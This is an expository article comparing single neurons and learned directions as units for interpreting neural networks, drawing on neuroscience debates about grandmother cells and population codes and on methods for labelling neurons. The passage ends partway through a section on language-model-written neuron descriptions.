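# Single neurons and populations of neurons as units for interpreting neural networks

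## Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list from it. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Nobody decides what their numbers should stand for. Training adjusts the network's weights (the constants in its arithmetic) until the output is right, and the hidden numbers become whatever helps produce that output. To explain how a trained network arrives at its output, a researcher has to choose which hidden numbers, or combinations of them, to examine and then work out what they mean.

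The obvious unit for interpreting a neural network is the neuron, a single number in a hidden layer. The main alternative is a pattern across many neurons, which researchers who study language models have favoured for some years. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, judged that few neurons in large language models have one clean meaning. Recent work has reopened the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about two hundred neurons could account for how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that learned patterns did about equally well. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites two more studies from the same year with similar results.

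### What a hidden layer computes

A neuron's arithmetic is short. It multiplies each number in the incoming list by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the nonlinearity. In symbols, the activation of neuron $i$ is

$$h_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the biases, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative totals into zero. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. The incoming list (3, 1) gives a total of 4 and so an activation of 4. The list (1, 3) gives a total of −2 and so an activation of 0. Without the nonlinearity a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just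 another weighted sum.

The activation vector is the list of all the activations in one layer for one input. A layer of 1,000 neurons represents each input as a point in 1,000-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that in a plain network, where each layer feeds only the next, this vector determines everything the later layers compute. It is therefore sensible to study a single layer.

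Transformers, the design behind present-day language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Attention blocks, which move information from one token to another, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which work on each token separately. Every block reads from the stream and adds its result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the blocks pass information to one another only through it.

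The neurons are inside the MLP blocks. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write out the computation, which in slightly simplified notation has two steps:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(r) + b_{\text{in}}\big), \qquad r_{\text{new}} = r + W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream at one token and $\gamma$ is a rescaling step. The entries of $a$ are the neurons. They lie off to one side of the stream, after the matrix that reads from it and before the matrix that writes back to it, so information can also pass a block by without going through its neurons at all. (In many recent models, Llama 3 among them, the block multiplies the output of the nonlinearity by another weighted sum before writing back. The neuron's activation is then the product.)

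An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards, has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a sentence of twenty tokens yields twenty activation vectors per block.

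### Which numbers count as neurons

Researchers define "neuron" differently. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that interpretability researchers work with, uses the word for any coordinate of any vector in the model, including the coordinates of what a block writes to the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* reserves it for coordinates of a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions, usually by applying a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately.

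The difference can change a result. Earlier work compared learned patterns with "neurons" taken from the MLP's output, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the activations. When Arora and colleagues used the entries of $a$ instead, they needed about a hundredth as many units to account for the same behaviour. So a claim that neurons work badly as units may be about a different set of numbers, such as the MLP's outputs. Here a neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, taken just after the nonlinearity. In a transformer this means one entry of $a$, so the coordinates of the residual stream don't count as neurons.

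### Directions

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. To read a direction $v$, one projects the activation vector onto it: multiply each activation by the matching weight and add up the products,

$$v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots + v_dh_d$$

with the weights scaled so that $v$ has length 1. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

A layer of two neurons shows why it is useful to consider directions in general, not only single neurons. Suppose the layer represents concept A along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and concept B along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. An input that contains A at strength 2 gives the activation vector (1.41, 1.41), and an input that contains B at strength 2 gives (1.41, −1.41). Neuron 1 has the same activation for both inputs, so its activation alone can't distinguish the concepts. Projecting onto A's direction gives 2 for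 the first input and 0 for the second, while projecting onto B's direction gives 0 and then 2, so the two directions separate the concepts exactly.

Neuron 2 looks more useful, since its sign differs between the two inputs, but it fails once the concepts can occur together. With A at strength $a$ and B at strength $b$, neuron 1 has activation $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and neuron 2 has activation $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. A zero on neuron 2 could mean that neither concept is present or that both are present equally. With both at strength 2 the vector is (2.83, 0), and the two projections still come out at 2 and 2. (A ReLU would never produce −1.41. For such a layer the numbers should be understood as departures from each neuron's average activation.)

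This flexibility makes the search harder. A researcher can go through all of a network's neurons one at a time, but $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible groups. There are infinitely many directions, and their weights are not part of the network, so, as Mueller and colleagues stress, researchers have to learn them with extra components that may introduce errors of their own.

### Features, and local and distributed codes

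A and B in the example stand for features, which here means properties of the input that the network represents internally. The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues weigh three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would rule out a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered and no chemist had yet noticed. The third, which they lean towards but call slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues settle for properties that most people would recognise. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, require only that a feature not break down into simpler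 independent factors, whether or not people would recognise it.

A code is the way a layer represents its features. A local code gives each feature its own neuron, while a distributed code spreads each feature over many neurons, which also help represent other features. The distinction goes back to *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986).

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the range from local to dense codes with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours, four shapes and neurons that are either on or off, a purely local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each combination such as "red square". A code with one neuron per colour and one per shape needs eight, two of which are on at a time. A dense code needs only four, since four on-off neurons have sixteen possible settings, but no single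 neuron corresponds to anything a person would name.

The eight-neuron version is local for colours and shapes but distributed for coloured shapes, so whether a code is local depends on which features one considers. Hinton makes the same point in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, where he defines a distributed representation as a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons, while noting that each neuron must represent something.

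In a sparse distributed code, each item activates a small subset of the neurons, and different items activate different subsets, which may overlap. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) treats this as a compromise between local and dense codes. With 100 on-off neurons, a local code can represent 100 items. A dense code can represent $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, but reading it requires checking the whole population, and two items present at once tend to interfere with each other. A code with exactly five neurons on at a time still has about 75 million patterns, and two of them seldom interfere.

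Overlap between patterns also has the benefit of helping a network generalize. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas share neurons, the changed connections lead it to predict that gorillas like onions too. With one neuron per species, the network would need some further process to apply what it learned about chimpanzees to gorillas.

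Foldiak and Endres also distinguish sparseness from selectivity. Sparseness is how few of a layer's neurons are active on one input. Selectivity is how much more strongly a single neuron responds to one class or concept than to the others, measured across many inputs. If every neuron in a layer responded only to faces, each would be highly selective, but a picture of a face would activate all of them.

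### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often conflate three claims about these codes: that a neuron responds to several features, that several neurons together represent a feature, and that a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

A neuron could respond to both cats and cars while no other neuron responded to either. It would represent two features, each confined to that one neuron, and the layer's activations would not distinguish a cat from a car. Conversely, ten neurons could all respond only to faces. The face feature would then be spread across ten neurons, each with a single meaning. Foldiak and Endres would still call this code local because no neuron responds to two items.

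If a layer has more features than neurons, some features must share neurons, since three features cannot each have their own neuron in a layer of two. Researchers call this superposition when the features lie along overlapping directions. But features can also share neurons when they don't outnumber them. In the two-neuron example, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are only two features. A rotation would turn the layer into a local code. Olah calls this a trivial kind of distributed representation, and Bereska and Gavves list it among the possible explanations for neurons with several meanings.

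If the features are only rotated, a set of perpendicular directions recovers every one of them exactly. But if there were a third concept C along (1, 0), an input containing only C at strength 2 would have a projection of 1.41 onto both A's direction and B's, so A and B would both seem partly present. Finding a neuron with several meanings does not show which of these two cases applies.

### What a good unit would do

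The practical question is whether single neurons, small groups of neurons, directions or whole layers let people predict, explain and change what a network does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that much of the comparison between neurons and directions can use the same tests, because both give one number for each input. Researchers repeatedly use four criteria to compare these units.

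One criterion for a unit of interpretation is recognisable meaning. A person should be able to describe the unit in words and use that description to predict which inputs activate it strongly.

Another is decodability, or how accurately the unit's activation predicts a given property of the input. Researchers usually measure this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict the property from the activation vector. Decodability is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the sixteen-neuron code for coloured shapes, a probe that adds up the four "red" neurons detects red perfectly, but Olah observes that it would be odd to say the code has a feature for red.

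A unit's causal effect is a separate criterion, because a unit can track a property that the rest of the network never uses. The standard test is ablation, which means setting the unit to zero or to its average value and seeing how the output changes. For anyone who wants to alter a network's behaviour, this criterion matters most.

The last is completeness, or whether the chosen units account for all of a behaviour or only a part of it. Arora and colleagues use a pair of measures for this. Let $m$ be a score for the behaviour, for instance how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. Write $m(M)$ for the score of the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the score with every candidate unit ablated, $m(C)$ for the score with only the chosen set $C$ left working, and $m(\overline C)$ for the score with only $C$ ablated. Then

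$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal is a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0. If the chosen units alone score 3.6, their faithfulness is 0.9. If the model still scores 2 without them, their completeness is 0.5, and half of the behaviour survives by some route the researcher has not found. The set of all units always gets perfect scores on both measures without explaining anything, so a small set that does well on both is more useful than a large one.

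Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best unit for interpreting a network depends on the goal. Neurons or even whole layers may be enough for finding where in a network a behaviour arises, and searching them takes little computation. They recommend starting from finer units, such as learned directions, when the goal is to explain how the network produces the behaviour and researchers have plenty of computing power but no prior hypothesis.

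## Single cells and populations in the study of the brain

Neuroscientists argued about single neurons and populations for decades before language models existed. Their tools shaped the argument. An electrode picks up one cell or a few, so physiologists described the brain one cell at a time for much of the twentieth century. They became able to record from hundreds of cells at once only later.

### The neuron doctrine and the grandmother cell

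Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that fire when a line at a particular angle appears in a particular place. They proposed that such cells feed into others that respond to combinations of features. In 1967 the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski extended this idea, reasoning that if every stage combines the outputs of the stage before, the highest stages could contain cells that each respond to one familiar person or object.

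Such cells are now called grandmother cells, a name that comes from a joke Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the joke, a neurosurgeon removes all of the several thousand cells that respond to a patient's mother, which erases the patient's concept of a mother, and then moves on to grandmother cells. The phrase later came to mean that exactly one cell represents each concept, but both Lettvin and Konorski supposed that many cells would respond to the same concept.

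Horace Barlow's *Single units and sensation* (1972) is the best-known statement of the single-cell view. It proposed that the senses are organised to represent the input as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible. Early in the visual system many cells are active and each conveys little, perhaps only that there is an edge at some spot. At the upper stages few cells are active, and each corresponds to a pattern about as complex as the things people have words for. A higher firing rate indicates greater certainty that the pattern is present. In Barlow's account, perceiving a whole scene still takes a combination of these "cardinal" cells, so in the terms introduced earlier he was describing a sparse code whose individual neurons have recognisable meanings.

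### Recordings from human patients

The most famous evidence for cells of this kind comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), a study of eight people whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a region important for forming lasting memories, to find where the seizures began. Fine wires at the electrode tips also recorded the activity of individual cells.

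In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures produced a response, then showed three to eight different pictures of the same subjects in a second session. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each. A recorded "unit" was either one cell or a few cells whose signals the researchers could not separate. Activity counted as a response only if it exceeded the unit's usual level by five standard deviations.

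Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those units responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. One unit in a patient's hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and was nearly silent for the other 80 pictures. In another patient, a unit responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A face and a string of letters share no visual feature that could plausibly explain this. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the Opera House, although the buildings also look somewhat alike.

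The researchers then measured how well each unit's activity separated pictures of one subject from all others. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the subject evokes a stronger response than a randomly chosen picture of something else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fifty-one units, about one in twenty of those recorded, scored higher for the subject than for any of 99 random groupings of the pictures. Their median score was 0.94.

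Quian Quiroga and colleagues still did not claim that there is one cell per person. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different subjects. The sessions were also too short to test more than a tiny fraction of the things a patient could recognise. If half an hour with about ninety pictures was enough to find one that activated a cell, the cell probably responded to other things too. In a recording the next day, the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

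Some arithmetic shows how misleading a short session can be. Suppose a cell responds to a fraction $a$ of everything a person can recognise. The chance that it responds to exactly $s$ out of $S$ unrelated pictures is

$$P(s) = \binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

Suppose a person recognises 20,000 things and each cell responds to 100 of them, so that $a$ is 0.5%. If the person is shown 88 pictures, the chance that a cell responds to none of them is 64%, to exactly one 28%, and to two or more about 7%. Four in five of the cells that respond to any picture would therefore seem to have a single meaning, even though each responds to 100 things.

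In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues worked backwards from recordings of 1,425 units in 34 sessions to estimate $a$, the fraction of cells that respond to a typical picture. Their best estimate was 0.54%. The region has about a billion cells, so a typical picture would activate about five million. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to between 50 and 150. Waydo and colleagues treat 0.54% as an upper bound, because many cells near an electrode never fire during a session and because the patients mostly saw familiar things. They also suggest that if the cells keep track of recently seen or familiar things, of which there may be only hundreds at a time, each cell might respond to just one or a few.

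Even at the upper bound, this code is very sparse compared with those in other regions. In part of the monkey's temporal cortex, for example, cells respond to about a third of the stimuli. The cells in human patients may also encode only part of what a person remembers. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that these cells mostly don't encode sensory detail, and that a full memory combines their activity with a representation of that detail in the neocortex.

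### Reading a movement from many cells

Recordings from the monkey motor cortex led to a different view. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) studied cells in its arm area. Each cell fires fastest when the arm moves in the cell's preferred direction, and more slowly the further the movement is from that direction. This tuning is so broad that every movement changes the activity of a large share of the cells, yet monkeys aim their arms precisely.

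Georgopoulos and colleagues recovered the direction by adding up arrows. Let $\mathbf{c}_i$ be an arrow of length 1 in cell $i$'s preferred direction, $f_i$ the cell's firing rate during the movement and $b_i$ its average rate. The population vector is

$$\mathbf{P} = \sum_i (f_i - b_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i$$

Take four cells with preferred directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each fires 20 times a second on average, and its rate changes by 10 times the cosine of the angle between the movement and its preferred direction. A movement at 30 degrees gives these values:

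| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from average | Contribution to $\mathbf{P}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.66 | +8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 90° | 25.00 | +5.00 | (0, 5) |
| 180° | 11.34 | −8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 270° | 15.00 | −5.00 | (0, 5) |

The 180-degree cell fires below its average, so its arrow flips and points towards 0 degrees. The contributions add up to (17.32, 10), an arrow at 30 degrees. None of the four firing rates is enough on its own to determine the direction. The first cell's rate of 28.66, for instance, fits a movement at 330 degrees just as well.

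The method works well only when the preferred directions are evenly spread. If a fifth cell with a preferred direction of 45 degrees is added to the four, the sum turns to about 35 degrees. A linear probe would correct for this by learning its weights from examples.

Each cell in the population vector has a clear meaning ("prefers 90 degrees"), though a single cell lacks precision. The calculation depends on knowing what each cell means, so the population vector is only a limited argument against single cells.

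### Coarse coding and overlapping patterns

Hinton and colleagues showed in 1986 that broad tuning can make a population of neurons more precise. They called this coarse coding. Suppose 100 on-off neurons have to represent the position of a point in a square. If each neuron covers its own tile in a 10-by-10 grid, a point moving straight across the square passes through 10 tiles, so the code distinguishes 10 positions. If each neuron instead responds anywhere within a circle half as wide as the square, and the circles are scattered at random, the point enters and leaves about 50 circles. The pattern of active neurons changes at each entry and exit, so the same 100 neurons distinguish roughly 100 positions.

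The advantage grows with the number of dimensions. For neurons with receptive fields of radius $r$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, precision rises in proportion to $r^{k-1}$, so in three dimensions doubling the radius makes the code four times as precise. But two points close together activate many of the same neurons, so they are hard to tell apart. Coarse coding therefore suits features that seldom occur near one another at the same time.

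In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues looked for overlapping codes in the human brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Six volunteers viewed eight categories of picture, including faces, houses, cats and shoes. The researchers split each person's data in half and found that a category's pattern in one half usually resembled its own pattern in the other half more than it resembled a different category's. When they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories under comparison, they could still identify the category from the remaining voxels.

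So the information was not confined to the places that responded most. But a voxel pools the activity of many thousands of cells, so Haxby's experiment cannot show whether a block of tissue that responds to both faces and shoes contains cells that respond to both, or two sets of cells that each respond to only one.

### Mixed selectivity

Cells in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and following rules, are harder to label than motor cells. Many respond to combinations of variables, such as a particular object when a particular rule applies. Physiologists call this mixed selectivity.

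A small example shows why mixed selectivity might be useful. Suppose a monkey should press a button when exactly one of two things is true: rule $R$ is in force, or the light $C$ is on. One cell has activation $R$ and another has activation $C$, each either 0 or 1. Comparing a weighted sum of the two with a threshold can't give the right answer in all four cases. Adding a third cell with activation $R + C$ doesn't help, because its activation is already a weighted sum of the other two. But if the third cell instead fires only when both are true, with activation $RC$, then $R + C - 2RC$ equals 1 in exactly the right cases. A cell whose response is not simply a sum of separate effects has nonlinear mixed selectivity, and only this kind of mixed selectivity adds to what a simple readout can do.

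Mattia Rigotti and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 on recordings of 237 prefrontal cells in monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects for one of two kinds of memory test. The 12 sequences and two tests made 24 conditions, which can be sorted into two groups in about 17 million ways. The researchers estimated how many of these groupings a linear classifier could learn, and from that how many dimensions the activity occupied. The number of dimensions was close to the maximum on correct trials but fell when the monkeys made mistakes. The researchers could also decode a variable from the population after removing each cell's individual selectivity for it.

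Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, point out a weakness in the finding about errors. A classifier can fail because a dimension is missing or because the cells are noisier. Cells are noisier when animals are exploring, and at least some errors occur during exploration.

It is also unclear how common these cells are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in the two regions it compares. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* finds that, in a number-comparison task, some prefrontal cells responded only to a number or only to the decision, while others responded to mixtures.

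Mixed selectivity can arise without learning. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a reservoir network, in which the connections among neurons are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the readout. About 99.9% of the network's 1,000 neurons showed mixed selectivity. Mixed neurons are therefore weak evidence that training has produced a special code.

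### Comparing whole patterns

If individual cells are hard to label, a researcher can skip the labels and ask which inputs a population treats as similar. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* divides the procedure into four steps:

1. Record the population's pattern of activity for each of $n$ stimuli.
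2. Compute how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli, which gives an $n \times n$ table called a representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Make the same table for another brain, a model or people's own similarity judgements, and measure how well the two tables agree.
4. Test whether they agree more than chance would predict.

The two systems need to receive the same stimuli, but their neurons don't have to correspond or even be equal in number. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used this method to compare fMRI patterns in people with single-cell recordings in monkeys, an experiment that *Representational maps in the brain* calls influential. Human voxels couldn't be paired with monkey cells, but the tables could be compared, and both showed a division between animate and inanimate things.

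The same property makes RSA unsuitable for deciding between single neurons and populations. Consider two networks with two neurons each:

| Stimulus | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (10, 0) | (11, 6) |
| Dog | (5, 0) | (7, 3) |
| Car | (0, 5) | (0, 4) |

In network 1, the first neuron responds only to animals and the second only to cars. In network 2, the second neuron responds to all three stimuli, and more to the car than to the dog. Network 2 is a rotated and shifted copy of network 1, so the straight-line distances are the same in both: 5 between cat and dog, 11.2 between cat and car, and 7.1 between dog and car. RSA based on these distances would find a perfect match, although network 2 has no neuron that responds only to cars.

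Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that, because of noise, the usual way of estimating patterns from fMRI data introduces similarities that the brain activity does not have.

### Localist codes and the population doctrine

By the 2000s, most researchers treated grandmother cells as a straw man. Jeffrey Bowers defended them in 2009, using a definition close to Konorski's. Under this definition, a localist cell stands for one thing, but many cells may stand for the same thing, and a cell may respond weakly to similar things. For example, in a model of reading with one unit per word, the unit for "blur" becomes partly active when the input is "blue", since three of the four letters match. It still stands for "blur" because of how the rest of the model uses it. Similarly, a cell that fires for both Aniston and Kudrow does not refute the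 theory.

David Plaut and James McClelland rejected Bowers's argument in 2010, as did Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman. Bowers was right that a cell's response to a second stimulus is not enough to determine what the cell represents. But a theory that allows many cells per concept and several responses per cell makes nearly the same predictions as a sparse distributed code, at least when an experimenter can only record cells firing. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how other cells use that activity.

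Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, described a trend towards treating populations of cells as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. Ebitz and Hayden set out the concepts that go with this view. The state space corresponds to the space of a layer's activation vectors, with brain cells in place of artificial neurons. In practice, activity occupies only part of this space, called the manifold. A coding dimension is a direction along which activity varies with some variable, and a subspace is a set of such directions. Dynamics are the forces that move the activity from one point to the next.

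One argument for studying populations is that cells with no tuning of their own can improve a readout. Suppose cell 1's activity is a signal plus some noise, and cell 2's activity is the same noise alone. Cell 2 does not vary with the signal, but subtracting its activity from cell 1's leaves only the signal. A researcher who kept only the tuned cells would discard cell 2 and could not remove the noise this way.

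Ebitz and Hayden do not want to abandon the study of single cells. They also caution that although researchers can decode an option's value from many brain regions, those signals may be by-products of choosing, with no function of their own.

### What carries over to artificial networks

The mathematical arguments apply to any network. Coarse coding is as precise in an artificial network as in a brain, and in both a simple readout needs nonlinear mixtures to solve the button problem. The example of the untuned cell also applies if a second feature replaces the noise. If one neuron's activation is $A + B$ and another's is $B$, reading $A$ requires both neurons.

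Several arguments from biology don't carry over to artificial networks. Spreading a concept over many cells helps a brain cope with cells that are noisy and sometimes die, but a trained network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, and it loses no neurons. (Some training methods do switch neurons off at random, which creates some of the same pressure to spread concepts out.) Keeping few cells active also saves a brain energy, but ordinary training includes no penalty for activity unless the designer adds one.

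Sampling is a much smaller problem in artificial networks, because researchers can record every neuron, without pooling them into voxels, on as many inputs as their computing power allows. The cell with a hundred meanings that looked like a specialist after 88 pictures would respond to about 50 of 10,000 pictures. But no set of inputs is exhaustive, so a neuron that has shown only one meaning may have others.

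The biggest difference between artificial networks and brains is that researchers can alter any neuron in an artificial network. Lettvin's operation on the mother cells was a joke because no surgeon could find and remove several thousand scattered cells. In an artificial network, the same operation is an ordinary ablation, and researchers can use it to find out how the rest of the network uses a neuron that responds to two things. This evidence was missing from the dispute over Bowers's definition.

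## How a single neuron is labelled, and how the label is tested

A neuron's label is a short description, such as "dogs" or "days of the week", of the inputs that activate it. Researchers mainly find labels by looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most, generating an image that activates it, comparing its activity with pictures that people have annotated, or asking a language model to write a description. Any of these labels is a guess about how the neuron responds to inputs that nobody has checked yet. Many early labels did badly when researchers tested them on new inputs.

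### The strongest examples

The simplest method is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look at the top ten or twenty. If they are all pictures of dogs, the label is "dogs". This is quick and doesn't require a list of concepts in advance.

Labelling a neuron from its top examples can miss its weaker responses. A neuron might have an activation of 10 on each of 100 passages of legal text and 4 on each of 2,000 recipes. Its top twenty inputs would all be legal text, but recipes would account for eight-ninths of its total activation. Later layers receive the weak activations too, so the label "legal text" would leave out most of what the neuron contributes.

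The label can also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early transformer. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two samples of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence they took one 768-number vector from the end of the last layer and called its coordinates neurons. (They are not neurons in the sense used here, but people read MLP neurons in the same way.)

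The top sentences for coordinate 221 followed a different pattern in each of three text sources. The top Quora questions all asked what a song meant, which made the coordinate seem easy to label. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia samples began with dates, and in those from the novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases.

To test whether such patterns were real, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single coordinates and in only 14% of the random sets. So the top sentences did have something in common, but it changed from one collection to another, with each coordinate having an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Directions chosen at random did just as well as single coordinates,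 with patterns in 82% of their sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are therefore likely to be close together and resemble one another, but this resemblance doesn't show that the direction represents what they have in common. The top examples from one dataset may also have weak activations compared with those from another. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations did not overlap. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every label on several datasets.

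### Synthesised images

For networks that process images, a researcher can also generate an input. The procedure starts from a random image and repeatedly calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, then adjusts the pixels to raise it. The network's weights stay fixed. A generated image avoids some coincidences in the dataset. If every photograph of a cow also contains grass, top examples can't show whether the neuron responds to the cow or the grass, but a generated image might.

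In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) considers these images weak evidence. They depend on the starting image, the random seed and the exact quantity the procedure maximises. In one well-known case, three runs on the same unit produced images in which people see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. The researchers who made the images concluded that the unit was polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to seemingly unrelated inputs. Freiesleben doubts that the images support any conclusion about meaning, because people readily find familiar objects in ambiguous pictures. At the least, the case shows that a single synthesised image is not enough to label a unit.

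### Overlap with annotated pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's impression with a score. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Each set of weights produces a whole grid of activations, and researchers usually treat the grid as one unit. Bau and colleagues compared these grids with a collection of pictures called Broden, in which labels mark the pixels that belong to each of about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit the method has three steps:

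1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of its picture and mark the pixels where the activation is above that level.
3. Compare the marked pixels $M$ with the pixels $L_c$ that belong to concept $c$.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union (IoU), with the sums running over the pictures:

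$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum |M \cap L_c|}{\sum |M \cup L_c|}$$

The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the score is above 0.04.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit marks 500 of a dataset's 100,000 patches, and dogs appear in 500. If 39 patches are in both groups, the IoU is 39/961, just over 0.04, so the unit gets the label "dog" even though more than nine-tenths of the patches it marks contain no dog. The match is still meaningful, because chance alone would produce an overlap of only two or three patches.

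Freiesleben criticises the low threshold and adds that even the best units shown in *Network Dissection* had an IoU of at most 0.3. The method itself limits the score, which weakens his second point. If a concept covers 2% of all pixels and a unit can mark only 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.25, even if every marked pixel belongs to the concept.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. Raters saw 15 pictures with the unit's most active regions highlighted. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted 37% and 82%. Early units respond to simple shapes and textures, few of which are in Broden, and the method can't assign a label that is missing from its list. (Rotating the layer's axes also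 left far fewer units with labels, a result that bears on whether neurons are special directions.)

Testing a long list of concepts also risks finding some that match a unit by luck. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) compared 660 diagnostic codes from hospital records with 4,608 coordinates of the layers of TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. With about three million pairs, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 150,000 matches in pure noise. Knauer and colleagues instead shuffled the diagnoses among hospital visits many times and judged the real scores against the highest scores from the shuffled data. Fewer than 1% of the coordinates had a significant match.

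### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can write labels without a fixed list of concepts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages of text marked with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a description. Then, given only the description and some passages, GPT-4 predicted the activations. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated.

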